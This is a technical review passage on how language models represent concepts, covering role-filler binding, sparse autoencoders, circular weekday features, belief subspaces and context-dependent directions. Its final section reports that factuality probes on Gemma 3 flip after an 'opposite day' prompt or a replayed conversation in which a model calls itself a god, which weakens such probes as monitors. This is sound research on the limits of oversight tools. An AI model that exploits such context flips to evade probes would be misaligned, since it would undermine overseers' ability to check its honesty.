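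A linear probe corresponds to unbinding, which approximately inverts W, applies the dual vector for a role, and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix of probe weights that needs no further training. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the resulting subject probe was right on 100% of test sentences, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, the unbinding probe was right on 90% and the trained probe on 99%.

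The constructed probes also fail where trained probes fail. In one recurrent network trained to reverse lists, the trained probe for the first number was right only 59% of the time and the constructed one 57%. The network still reproduced that number perfectly, so it must have stored it. Zhang and McCoy take this as evidence of structure that linear probes cannot fully recover. The number's contribution may instead be small compared with the variance the encoder misses. The trained probes also had only five passes through the data.

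For a sparse autoencoder, the derivation gives one latent to each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject". The latent uses the role's dual vector to recover the filler, then measures how closely it matches the filler in the latent's own pair. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96. In each of the six models, a latent is more active on a random sentence that contains its pair than on a random one that doesn't at least 95% of the time on average.

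On the three language models, the constructed autoencoders scored 0.98 to 0.99, far above the encoder they were built from. The encoder predicts the vector from three words, whereas the autoencoder receives the vector itself and can adjust the strength of every latent. More than three latents can be active, because a latent also responds to fillers that resemble its own. The higher score therefore doesn't show that three pairs are enough to rebuild the vector.

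Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". They calculated the activation to insert by subtracting one bound pair and adding another, instead of copying it from a run with a different subject. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of calculated and copied activations correlated above 0.999 in each of the three language models.

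### A sparse dictionary of 159 pairs

For these sentences, the tensor product code is an example of the sparse hypothesis it seems to rival. The 77 possible subjects, 77 possible objects and five verbs make 159 pairs of a word and a role. Applying W to each pair's matrix gives 159 fixed directions. Every sentence is represented as the sum of three of these directions plus a constant, so under 2% of the dictionary is active. The code uses what Olah calls composition. It does not need superposition, because every model in the study has a layer wider than 159.

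A list of 159 atoms does not show that the pairs are built from only 82 fillers and three roles. It omits the fact that "chef as subject" and "chef as object" share a filler, and that "chef as subject" and "actor as subject" share a role.

The good fits do not show that the networks use these shared parts. For the embedding models, filler vectors have 128 dimensions and role vectors have four, so all 82 fillers can be linearly independent, as can the three roles. The 159 matrices are then linearly independent too, and W can map each one to any direction. On sentences made of familiar pairs, the encoder can therefore imitate any dictionary of 159 unrelated atoms. It also takes more parameters to describe than such a dictionary. For a layer of width 4,096, W alone has about 2.1 million entries, while 159 freely chosen atoms have about 650,000.

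The four derivations don't settle whether the bound pairs have internal structure, because they would also work if the pairs were unrelated atoms. Analogies cancel as long as each pair always contributes the same vector. Probes can read linearly independent atoms, an autoencoder can have a latent for each, and patching can exchange one atom for another. Zhang and McCoy do establish that a sum of bound pairs explains a good deal about these models.

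### Pairs the encoder has never seen

One way to test whether the network builds "professor as subject" from a filler and a role is to withhold some word-role pairs when training the encoder. If it does, an encoder that has learned both parts can compute the direction for a withheld pair. If "professor as subject" were an unrelated atom, sentences with the professor as object would provide no information about its direction.

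McCoy and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial models whose codes they had written. The encoder generalised to new filler-role pairs only when the model combined fillers and roles systematically.

Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. The embedding models' average R² was 0.95 on sentences with at least one withheld word-role pair, compared with 0.97 on sentences made only of familiar pairs. This is weaker evidence of binding than it appears, because most of the sentences with withheld pairs contain two familiar pairs and only one new one. A noun may also contribute much the same vector in either position. If so, a plain sum of word vectors would predict most of the sentence's vector, and R² would be high without any binding.

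Their test on number lists is stricter because the network must put each number in the right position. They withheld one number at each of the six positions. The decoder gave the right answer for 94% of lists that contained a withheld pair of number and position, ranging from 82% for one network to 100% for two others. But if the lists were drawn at random, about 88% of those with a withheld pair contained only one. If the code separately recorded which numbers were present, the decoder could get these lists right by putting the leftover number in the leftover position.

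McCoy and colleagues allow for this by testing inputs with several new pairs. If n pairs are new, a code without systematic binding could at best identify the n leftover items and guess their order, with a 1 in n! chance of being right. Its accuracy is therefore limited to 100% for one new pair, 50% for two and about 17% for three. With larger numbers of new pairs, the encoder scored well above this limit for all but one of the letter networks, and for the full stops in all seven language models they studied. In GPT-OSS, it scored clearly above the limit on five of six tasks, all except arithmetic.

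This is the best evidence in either paper that networks reuse fillers and roles. It counts against the idea that each atom is a self-contained unit, because an atom's direction is partly predictable from those of related atoms. It does not refute the sparse hypothesis, since the activation vector can still be a sum of a few atoms. McCoy and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks also store some concepts as atoms.

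It also does not show that the networks themselves can handle new combinations, because they had already learned the pairs that were withheld from the encoder. Language networks often do badly when a familiar word appears in a new position. In a study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a combination may get an orderly vector only if it occurs in the training data.

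### Reading a role for new nouns

One might expect a language model with a systematic code to have a single direction for "is the agent", which a probe could learn from some nouns and apply to others. The tensor product predicts otherwise. Swapping doctor and nurse in "the doctor treated the nurse" changes the code by

(v(doctor) − v(nurse)) ⊗ (r(agent) − r(patient))

up to sign, where ⊗ is the tensor product. Because the nouns appear in this product, the change for driver and passenger may lie in an entirely different direction. A probe trained on some pairs of nouns can then fail on others even though the binding rule is the same.

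Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, found results that fit this prediction. They tested linear probes on three models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, and a driver and a passenger. At the last token of the sentence, a probe identified the agent with 97.5 to 98.9% accuracy for pairs of nouns it had been trained on. For a new pair, accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected by chance, which they attribute to the set-up of the test. At the noun's own token, accuracy on new pairs was 59 to 64%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the test used only three pairs of nouns.

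Dawlah and colleagues also rebuilt each activation vector from 16 directions, chosen from a dictionary with one direction per token in the model's vocabulary. Probes on these reconstructions identified the agent only 57 to 59% of the time, slightly less often than probes on 16 random dimensions. Probes on what the reconstruction left out were right 95 to 98% of the time. A short list of active words thus omits who did what to whom, even though the full vector contains that information. This is evidence against a dictionary of words, but little evidence against dictionaries that can include directions for a word in a particular role.

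However, the word directions sometimes mattered for binding. In the largest Gemma model, removing the ten that were most active at the noun's token reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect.

### When binding becomes dense

In longer texts, a single activation vector may have to hold many bound pairs. McCoy and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-OSS on six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced the model's activation vectors for the input, at every layer, with vectors produced by an encoder. The model did better when each new vector encoded its own token and all the tokens before it than when it encoded only its own token. With roles suited to the task, the vectors that included earlier tokens kept the model within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every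 task.

Edits to these pairs changed the model's behaviour as expected. For the sentence "the economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, and the model answered as if the economists were polite. Such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. Edits that changed a word worked almost as well when applied only to that word's own vectors, but edits that changed its role did not, so information about structure seems to be spread over many tokens.

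A code can represent many word-position pairs and still be sparse. With 50,000 words and 1,000 positions, there are 50 million possible pairs, more than the 34 million latents in Anthropic's large dictionary. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a description that treats each pair as a separate atom becomes impractically long. But each position holds only one word, so at most 1,000 pairs, or 0.002% of the total, are active at once.

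The code does become dense if each filler consists of many properties that vary independently. Suppose each filler has 40 properties, each equal to +1 or −1. One role then has 2⁴⁰ possible fillers, about a trillion, which is far too many for a dictionary with an atom for every bound pair. With 25 filled roles, there are 1,000 factors, all non-zero on every input, as in the dense code considered earlier. In the extreme case, each filler is a single number, each role is a factor, and the tensor product representation is simply a dense code.

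Fillers of this kind also use up the layer's dimensions quickly. If they can vary freely in 128 dimensions, recovering them exactly with a linear map takes 128 dimensions for each role, so a layer of width 4,096 has room for 32 roles.

Smolensky's formalism allows fillers with graded values and fillers that are themselves structures, such as a clause inside a sentence. Neither of the 2026 papers fits an encoder with such fillers. Both draw their fillers from fixed lists of words, letters or numbers, so each bound pair is either present or absent by design. Their experiments therefore support compositional codes rather than unrelated atoms, but could not have shown whether the fillers inside a language model are dense.

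## Features that fill a subspace

A filler with many graded properties would occupy several dimensions of a layer. The days of the week seem to do the same in several language models, where they lie in order around a circle. In 2024 Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, argued that superposition does not explain this order.

Mendel judged an explanation of a layer by whether someone could build a working copy from it. Suppose the explanation lists every feature, with its meaning and when it is active, and adds that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary. The copy would have a direction for each day of the week, but nothing would put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, so any later layer that relied on the order would fail. Supplying the exact directions would fix the copy, but he did not count a large table of numbers as an explanation.

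In the basic toy model of superposition, directions overlap because the layer has fewer dimensions than features, so it shouldn't matter which features overlap. But in real dictionaries, related features tend to have similar directions. Listing the overlap between every pair of directions would determine their arrangement, apart from a rotation. Mendel was unsure whether this would count as understanding. A commenter replied that the list already contains everything interesting about the arrangement, so it restates the problem.

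Mendel also described how a sparse dictionary could succeed without finding the real organisation of a layer. In a space where the distance between two sentences matches the difference in their meaning, a sentence about a blue boat would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. A clustering method would find "blue" and "boat", but only because of how the distances work.

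### Features that do not split

The weekday circle comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to distinguish a truly multi-dimensional feature from several simple features that share a subspace. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions on the inputs where the feature is active:

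- The groups are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture. On some inputs b is zero and only a varies, while the other inputs occupy a separate region. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. A circle is irreducible, partly because its coordinates are never independent. However we place the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. A circle also isn't a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

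Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates under any rotation, and it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. The weekdays in GPT-2 small scored 0.95 bits and 48%, so they appeared less reducible than typical groups of latents.

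Engels and colleagues then revise the superposition hypothesis to

x ≈ V₁u₁ + V₂u₂ + …

where each uᵢ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and only a few features are active at once. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every uᵢ is a single number.

They looked for such features by grouping autoencoder latents whose atoms point in similar directions, rebuilding activation vectors from one group at a time, and applying principal component analysis to the results. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component reflects how strongly the feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

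Few other groups had a recognisable shape. When the researchers ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the two scores, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th, and nobody has a clear interpretation for most of the others. One of the researchers later wrote that, of about 2,000 groups in Mistral, only the two circles seemed clearly interesting. There may be few such features, or they may have too many dimensions to recognise in a two-dimensional plot.

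### Moving a point around the circle

A model can contain a circle without using it for arithmetic. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", about as many as guessing would give. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, GPT-2 answered 10 correctly, Mistral 125 and Llama 143.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle. At each layer, they projected the activation vectors at the token for the starting day onto the five directions with the most variance. They then fitted a linear map from the five resulting coordinates to a circle, with day number j at the point (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)). They moved the point to another day's position and set everything outside that plane to its average over all questions. If the model uses the circle, it should answer as if the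 question had started from the new day.

In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. It usually worked better than replacing all five directions, but the comparison is uneven because replacing those directions left information about the original day in the rest of the vector. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

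The fitted map is weak evidence of a circle, because a linear map with five inputs could bring many other arrangements of seven points fairly close to a circle. A better test used the plane that the autoencoder had found in Mistral's layer 8. Intervening on that plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. Two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect.

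Two further tests suggest that positions between the seven days are also meaningful. When the researchers moved the point across the plane, inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. "Very early on Monday" landed on the side of Monday nearer to Sunday, while "very late on Monday" landed nearer to Tuesday.

### A circle made of single directions

Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation, in which correlated one-dimensional features form the circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) credit Prieto's team and Karkada's team with showing that similarities between weekdays in the training data shape the geometry inside a model.

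A calculation shows how such a circle could arise. Suppose each day has its own direction of length 1, and only one day is active at a time. Suppose also that the dot product of two directions is 0.6 if the days are one day apart, 0.3 if they are two apart and 0.1 if they are three apart, counting Sunday and Monday as neighbours. The seven activation vectors vary along six dimensions, but the first two principal components account for 72% of their variance, and in that plane the days form a regular heptagon in calendar order.

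These seven features are a mixture by Engels and colleagues' definition. In six dimensions, some linear reading is zero for six of the days and non-zero for the seventh, which gives a mixture index of 6/7, or 86%. But in the plane of the heptagon, no line passes through more than two corners, so the index falls to 2/7, or 29%, and the features look even less like a mixture than the real weekdays did. Tests on two dimensions at a time therefore can't rule out seven single features.

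The interventions don't rule out seven separate day features either. The plane separates all seven days, so later layers could detect each day with its own linear detector, and the angle would determine which detector responds most strongly. "Very early on Monday" could activate the Monday feature strongly and the Sunday feature weakly. The best evidence that the plane is a unit is that the models still gave the expected answers after the researchers averaged out the other dimensions, whereas seven separate features would use all six dimensions.

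Wurgaft and colleagues compared two ways of moving between representations of days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the output moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

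The researchers conclude that the curved geometry shapes the model's behaviour. But the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so those days should appear in the output even if each day has its own separate feature. Separate features would also make Monday fade and Thursday grow along a straight line. In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that produce the natural sequence of outputs, and the solutions followed the curve. This is some evidence that the curve matters between the averages, though the targets included the outputs at the averages themselves.

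They also compared distances between activations with distances between the corresponding outputs. For the weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 when activation distance was measured along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. Straight-line distance between activations can therefore be a poor guide to how differently a model will behave.

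### Counting along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found a curve with a clearer purpose in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports that the model represents a count of characters along this curve, and that different autoencoder latents respond to different stretches of it. Place cells in the brain similarly respond to different locations in an animal's surroundings. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, twist and align the curve to compute the distance to the end of the line.

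If counts lie on a curve instead of a straight line, every count can have its own linear detector. A straight cut can separate any one point on a circle or an arc from all the others, whereas a threshold neuron reading a straight line could detect "more than 40" but not "exactly 40". With many values, the margin in two dimensions is small. If 100 counts sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, a detector that outputs 1 for its own count outputs 0.998 for the neighbouring ones. Bending the curve through more dimensions can widen this margin.

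Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted how many principal components were needed to describe the averages. For the depth of nested brackets and the column number in a table, one component accounted for over 90% of the variance. Code indentation needed two or three, and the size of a number needed four or five, with no clear order.

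A curve with over 90% of its variance in one component is nearly straight, so the brackets and columns fit the one-dimensional picture well. The result for brackets may mostly reflect whether a token is inside any brackets, because in the smaller Gemma model depth zero has a distinct direction, while depths two to ten share nearly the same direction. Disrupting the main directions made a probe far less accurate for every quantity, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the models' own output changed.

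### What a dictionary does to a curve

Each of an autoencoder's atoms is a single direction, so it needs several of them to represent a curve. Two perpendicular atoms span the plane of a circle centred on the origin, but their strengths can't be negative, so together they reach only a quarter of the circle. Reaching every point on it takes at least three atoms.

The sparsity penalty favours using more atoms. Suppose N atoms of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Two neighbouring atoms can exactly reconstruct any point on the circle between them, with an average L1 penalty of (N/π)tan(π/N). If only one atom may be active, the worst error is sin(π/N). Both values fall as N grows.

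| Atoms (N) | Average L1 cost, two active | Worst error, one active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 87% of the radius |
| 7 | 1.07 | 43% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 20% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 5% |

An autoencoder can lower its penalty by giving each short stretch of a curve its own atom, although the reduction from adding more atoms soon becomes very small. A limit of one active atom would lead the autoencoder to divide the curve much more finely.

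*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface:

- In compact capture, one fixed group of atoms rebuilds every point, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.
- In shattering, different atoms cover different stretches and are rarely active together.
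- In dilution, many atoms overlap along the manifold and no small group accounts for it.

The researchers first tested this on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from a few shapes in 128 dimensions, and the autoencoders had 512 latents. Compact capture worked best with about four active latents per input. The shapes shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

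Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and 64, 128 or 256 latents were active per input. The researchers kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept's manifold occupies, which indicates dilution.

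Most autoencoders represented calendar years with some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. This resembles the block dictionaries for the 12-factor code. Ten digit latents and ten decade latents could cover a century with two active at a time, whereas one latent per year would take 100. For weekdays, different latents dominated near different days.

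Colours form a bowl in the raw activations, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. No single latent shows this shape. Projecting the activations onto the subspace spanned by the three most relevant latents recovered the bowl better than the latents' strengths did. A subspace may also stay the same across training runs even if each run divides it into different latents.

Finding these groups without labels is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues tried several measures on latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures. They separated the three concepts well by measuring how often latents are active together, and also by using an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents interacts after accounting for the others. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate the concepts well. One of the weekday study's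 authors has reported the opposite, finding interesting groups with similarity of direction but none with a measure of joint activity.

The researchers used the Ising model to recover groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the method a workaround because latents that contribute to several concepts blur the groups.

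This evidence does not fully support their claim that manifolds are "ubiquitous" in language models. They chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote sentences in which little else changes, so principal component analysis was likely to show an ordered shape. Engels and colleagues, who started from the latents rather than from chosen concepts, found only a handful of manifolds.

### Beliefs in separate subspaces

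In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) predict the geometry before training the network, whereas the researchers in all the cases above noticed a shape and then looked for its purpose. They use a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state.

An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. With three states, the belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it has two dimensions and lies in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about the state, and the center represents all three states being equally likely.

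Suppose five such three-state processes run at the same time. Together they have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. A belief over all the combinations needs 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The 10 dimensions are enough if the beliefs are independent. For instance, if one two-state process is in state A with probability 0.9 and another is in state A with probability 0.3, the four joint probabilities are 0.27, 0.63, 0.03 and 0.07, which can all be calculated from 0.9 and 0.3.

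The beliefs remain independent if each new token updates every process separately. To write this condition, let the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contain the probabilities of emitting token x and moving from each hidden state to each other one. It must then factor as

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

where ⊗ is the tensor product that also appears in Smolensky's role-filler codes. Processes may still influence one another through the symbols they emit, because the observer sees those.

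Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of five processes. Three were ordinary three-state processes and two were generalised versions. Beliefs about each process have two dimensions. Each of 432 tokens stood for one combination of the five outputs, but the token numbers did not reveal this. The main network had four layers of width 120 and read sequences of eight tokens. It was too narrow to hold 242 dimensions, so the researchers also trained networks of width 480.

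A linear map recovered all five beliefs from the activations. Capturing 95% of the variance in the main network took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The trained figure is close to the 10 predicted for separate beliefs and far below the 135 predicted for a joint one. The wider networks gave similar results.

To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied its outputs while holding the other four fixed. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions separately and 12 together, so their subspaces shared few dimensions. A direct measure of overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two dimensions of each subspace, which hold the beliefs.

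### When the parts are not independent

Shai and colleagues broke the independence by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε, without marking which tokens were genuine. This links the beliefs about the processes. Suppose two processes each have two equally likely states, a genuine token reveals both states, and half the tokens are random. After a token that indicates A for both processes, the probability that both are in A is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each process on its own is in A with probability 0.75, but multiplying these probabilities gives only 0.5625, because it ignores the fact that the token either reveals both states or gives no information about either.

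At every noise level, the networks shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues see this as a built-in preference for separate beliefs. Alternatively, training may reach separate beliefs first only because they bring most of the improvement in prediction.

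*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that react to one another. Each agent has a hidden memory and receives the other agents' actions as inputs. If every action appears in the tokens, an observer can still update a separate belief about each agent.

In one experiment, N agents passed messages around a ring. Representing separate beliefs takes 8N dimensions, while representing a joint belief takes 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, that is 40 and 59,048 dimensions. Because much of the variance lies in fewer dimensions, the researchers compared how many dimensions each representation would need to capture 95% of it. With three, four and five agents, the trained networks came within one dimension of the prediction for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions, up to 11 times as many.

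Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether a network uses these subspaces. In a system of two agents, they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those of a perfect observer with the new belief. The intervention did not work as well on every process they tried.

Hiding one agent's actions removed much of the advantage. In another pair of agents, a perfect observer needed 8 dimensions when all actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The trained networks needed an average of 16 dimensions in the first case and 27 in the second to capture 95% of the variance, and hiding the actions raised the number in all ten comparisons. This could be a problem for natural language. A text leaves out most of what the people in it do and think, so a model that reads only the text may need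 beliefs that do not separate cleanly.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, so showing that a process can be divided into parts is not a discovery in itself. The division reduces the number of dimensions needed only when the parts are small.

### Looking for beliefs in a language model

These networks were tiny, and their data came from processes with known hidden states. Nobody knows the corresponding states for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) nonetheless searched for belief triangles in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The method sorts 16,384 autoencoder latents into groups that span small subspaces. It then describes each activation in a group as a mixture of a few extreme points, which would be the triangle's corners.

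Thirteen groups had a suitable shape. But latents that each cover a different part of a subspace can also produce a triangle, even if the model tracks no probabilities. Levinson therefore tested whether the position in the triangle predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent does. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of these passed in both. According to the reported figures, none of three control groups of random latents passed, although a caption in the paper mentions one that did.

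This test has a weakness, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a single latent provides only one. Two unrelated features could pass the test together. A comparison with all the latents in the group would be fairer. The control groups partly address this problem, but there were only three.

Levinson also tried to steer the model towards particular corners. Only one of the five groups both passed the prediction test and could be steered. Its three corners seem to represent grammatical first, second and third person. It scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best control group. A second language model, used to judge the texts, could not recognise one of the corners even without steering. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

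The method had worked moderately well on a small transformer trained on five known processes, recovering all five with an average R² of 0.61. In that network, the same principal components often showed beliefs about several processes. Principal components can mix two perpendicular subspaces that have similar variance, so this result doesn't show that the subspaces themselves overlap, and it need not contradict the separate subspaces that Shai and colleagues found.

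### Dense inside and sparse across

The revised superposition hypothesis combines sparse and dense coding. Only a few subspaces are active on a given input, as in the sparse hypothesis, but all the coordinates within each active subspace vary together, as in a dense code. Bhalla and colleagues assume the same structure in their theory, which uses a sum of points from a few of many manifolds.

There is fair evidence that the coding within these subspaces is dense. Both coordinates of the weekday circle are usually non-zero when a text mentions a day, and interventions on the circle change the model's answers. In the belief experiments, every position in a triangle has a meaning, so two directions inside a subspace overlap because they represent similar predictions, not because the layer is short of room. Shai and colleagues suggest that such subspaces could explain why some autoencoder latents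 are active on a large share of inputs.

The claim that only a few subspaces are active at once has hardly been tested. It is plausible for weekdays, which most texts never mention. But the belief experiments contain no sparsity across subspaces, because all five processes run all the time and all ten dimensions vary on every input. By the definition used here, that is a dense code divided into separate subspaces. If a language model tracked 500 such processes throughout a text, 1,000 dimensions would vary constantly, and even a dictionary that needed only one active atom per triangle would need 500 active atoms per input.

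The compromise stays close to the sparse hypothesis when the subspaces are small and few are active at once. If 30 two-dimensional features are active, 60 coordinates describe the activation vector, which is still sparse for a layer with thousands of dimensions. If the subspaces are large or always active, the representation approaches a dense code. Researchers have not counted the active subspaces on ordinary text because they would first need a reliable way to find them.

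## Directions whose meaning changes with context

A direction or subspace can serve as a unit of explanation only if it means the same thing from one text to the next. That condition fails in a context-dependent code, where each property is linearly readable within any one context, but its direction, or the sign of its direction, differs between contexts. A context can be an instruction, a role or the conversation so far. Binding can have a similar effect, since the direction for "is the agent" may change with the noun.

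### Two contexts and one property

Let z be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 in context A and −1 in context B. Suppose a layer holds

x = czf + cg

where f and g are perpendicular directions of length 1. The dot product of x with f is z in context A and −z in context B. A probe trained in A is therefore right about every statement in A and wrong about every statement in B.

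Training on both contexts doesn't solve the problem. The activation vectors lie at the four corners of a square, with the true statements at opposite corners. As in the example of mixed selectivity, no straight line can separate them from the false ones, and a linear regression explains none of the variance in z. A later layer could still compute whether a statement is true by multiplying the readings along f and g, but that step is nonlinear.

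A fixed dictionary can describe these activations in two ways. It can have an atom along f, which is active for true statements in A and false statements in B, so a label of "true" based on texts from A will be wrong throughout B. Or it can have an atom for each corner, which makes the labels correct ("true in A", "true in B" and so on) but requires a separate atom for truth in every context. With 1,000 properties and 1,000 contexts, that would be a million atoms, though the code could still be sparse because only the current context's atoms would be active.

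Rotation is a milder problem than a change of sign. If truth lies along f in context A and along a perpendicular direction h in context B, a probe trained in A gives zero for everything in B, but the probe f + h works in both. So when a probe performs at chance in a new context, a probe that works in both contexts may still exist. Perfectly inverted performance suggests a change of sign.

Any claim about a feature therefore has to include the dataset. Under the definition Lee and colleagues use, truth in the square example is linearly represented over A and over B separately, but not over the two together.

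### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report flips of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions and gave the model each one with both possible answers. They trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether an answer was factual from the activation vector at the answer token, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then calculated a margin, the probe's reading for the factual answer minus its reading for the other answer, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe tends to give the non-factual answer the higher reading.

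The simplest test used a prompt that announced it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, followed by two examples. After these three exchanges, the margin on new questions was negative. A probe for ethical answers also flipped. Both probes flipped in Qwen3 14B as well, though with more noise.

The probe might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by the real facts. They then replayed two conversations produced by other systems. One was a published conversation about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

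Even with the improved probe, the margin turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. It stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The pattern was present from about layer 24, where factuality first became reliably readable, and persisted through the later layers. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
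|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret, because whether a language model has experiences is itself disputed.

The flip was similar whether or not Gemma had written the conversation itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved much of the way back but remained negative. Science fiction stories had far less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more.

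The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker flips, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Size itself may matter, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context. A test on Qwen3 14B was inconclusive about whether the conversation results extend to another family of models, because the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

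Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no labels, did no better. It looks for a direction that gives consistent readings for the two answers to a question. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that correctly classified at least 90% of new generic questions when no conversation came before them. After a long conversation, even those directions often did worse than chance on generic questions.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a direction fitted to activations just before the answer. Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no conversation and towards "No" after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no conversation. These experiments don't test the factuality probe, which reads the activation after the answer. The study also covers only a few conversations and does not identify the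 mechanism behind the flips.

### Words on a grid

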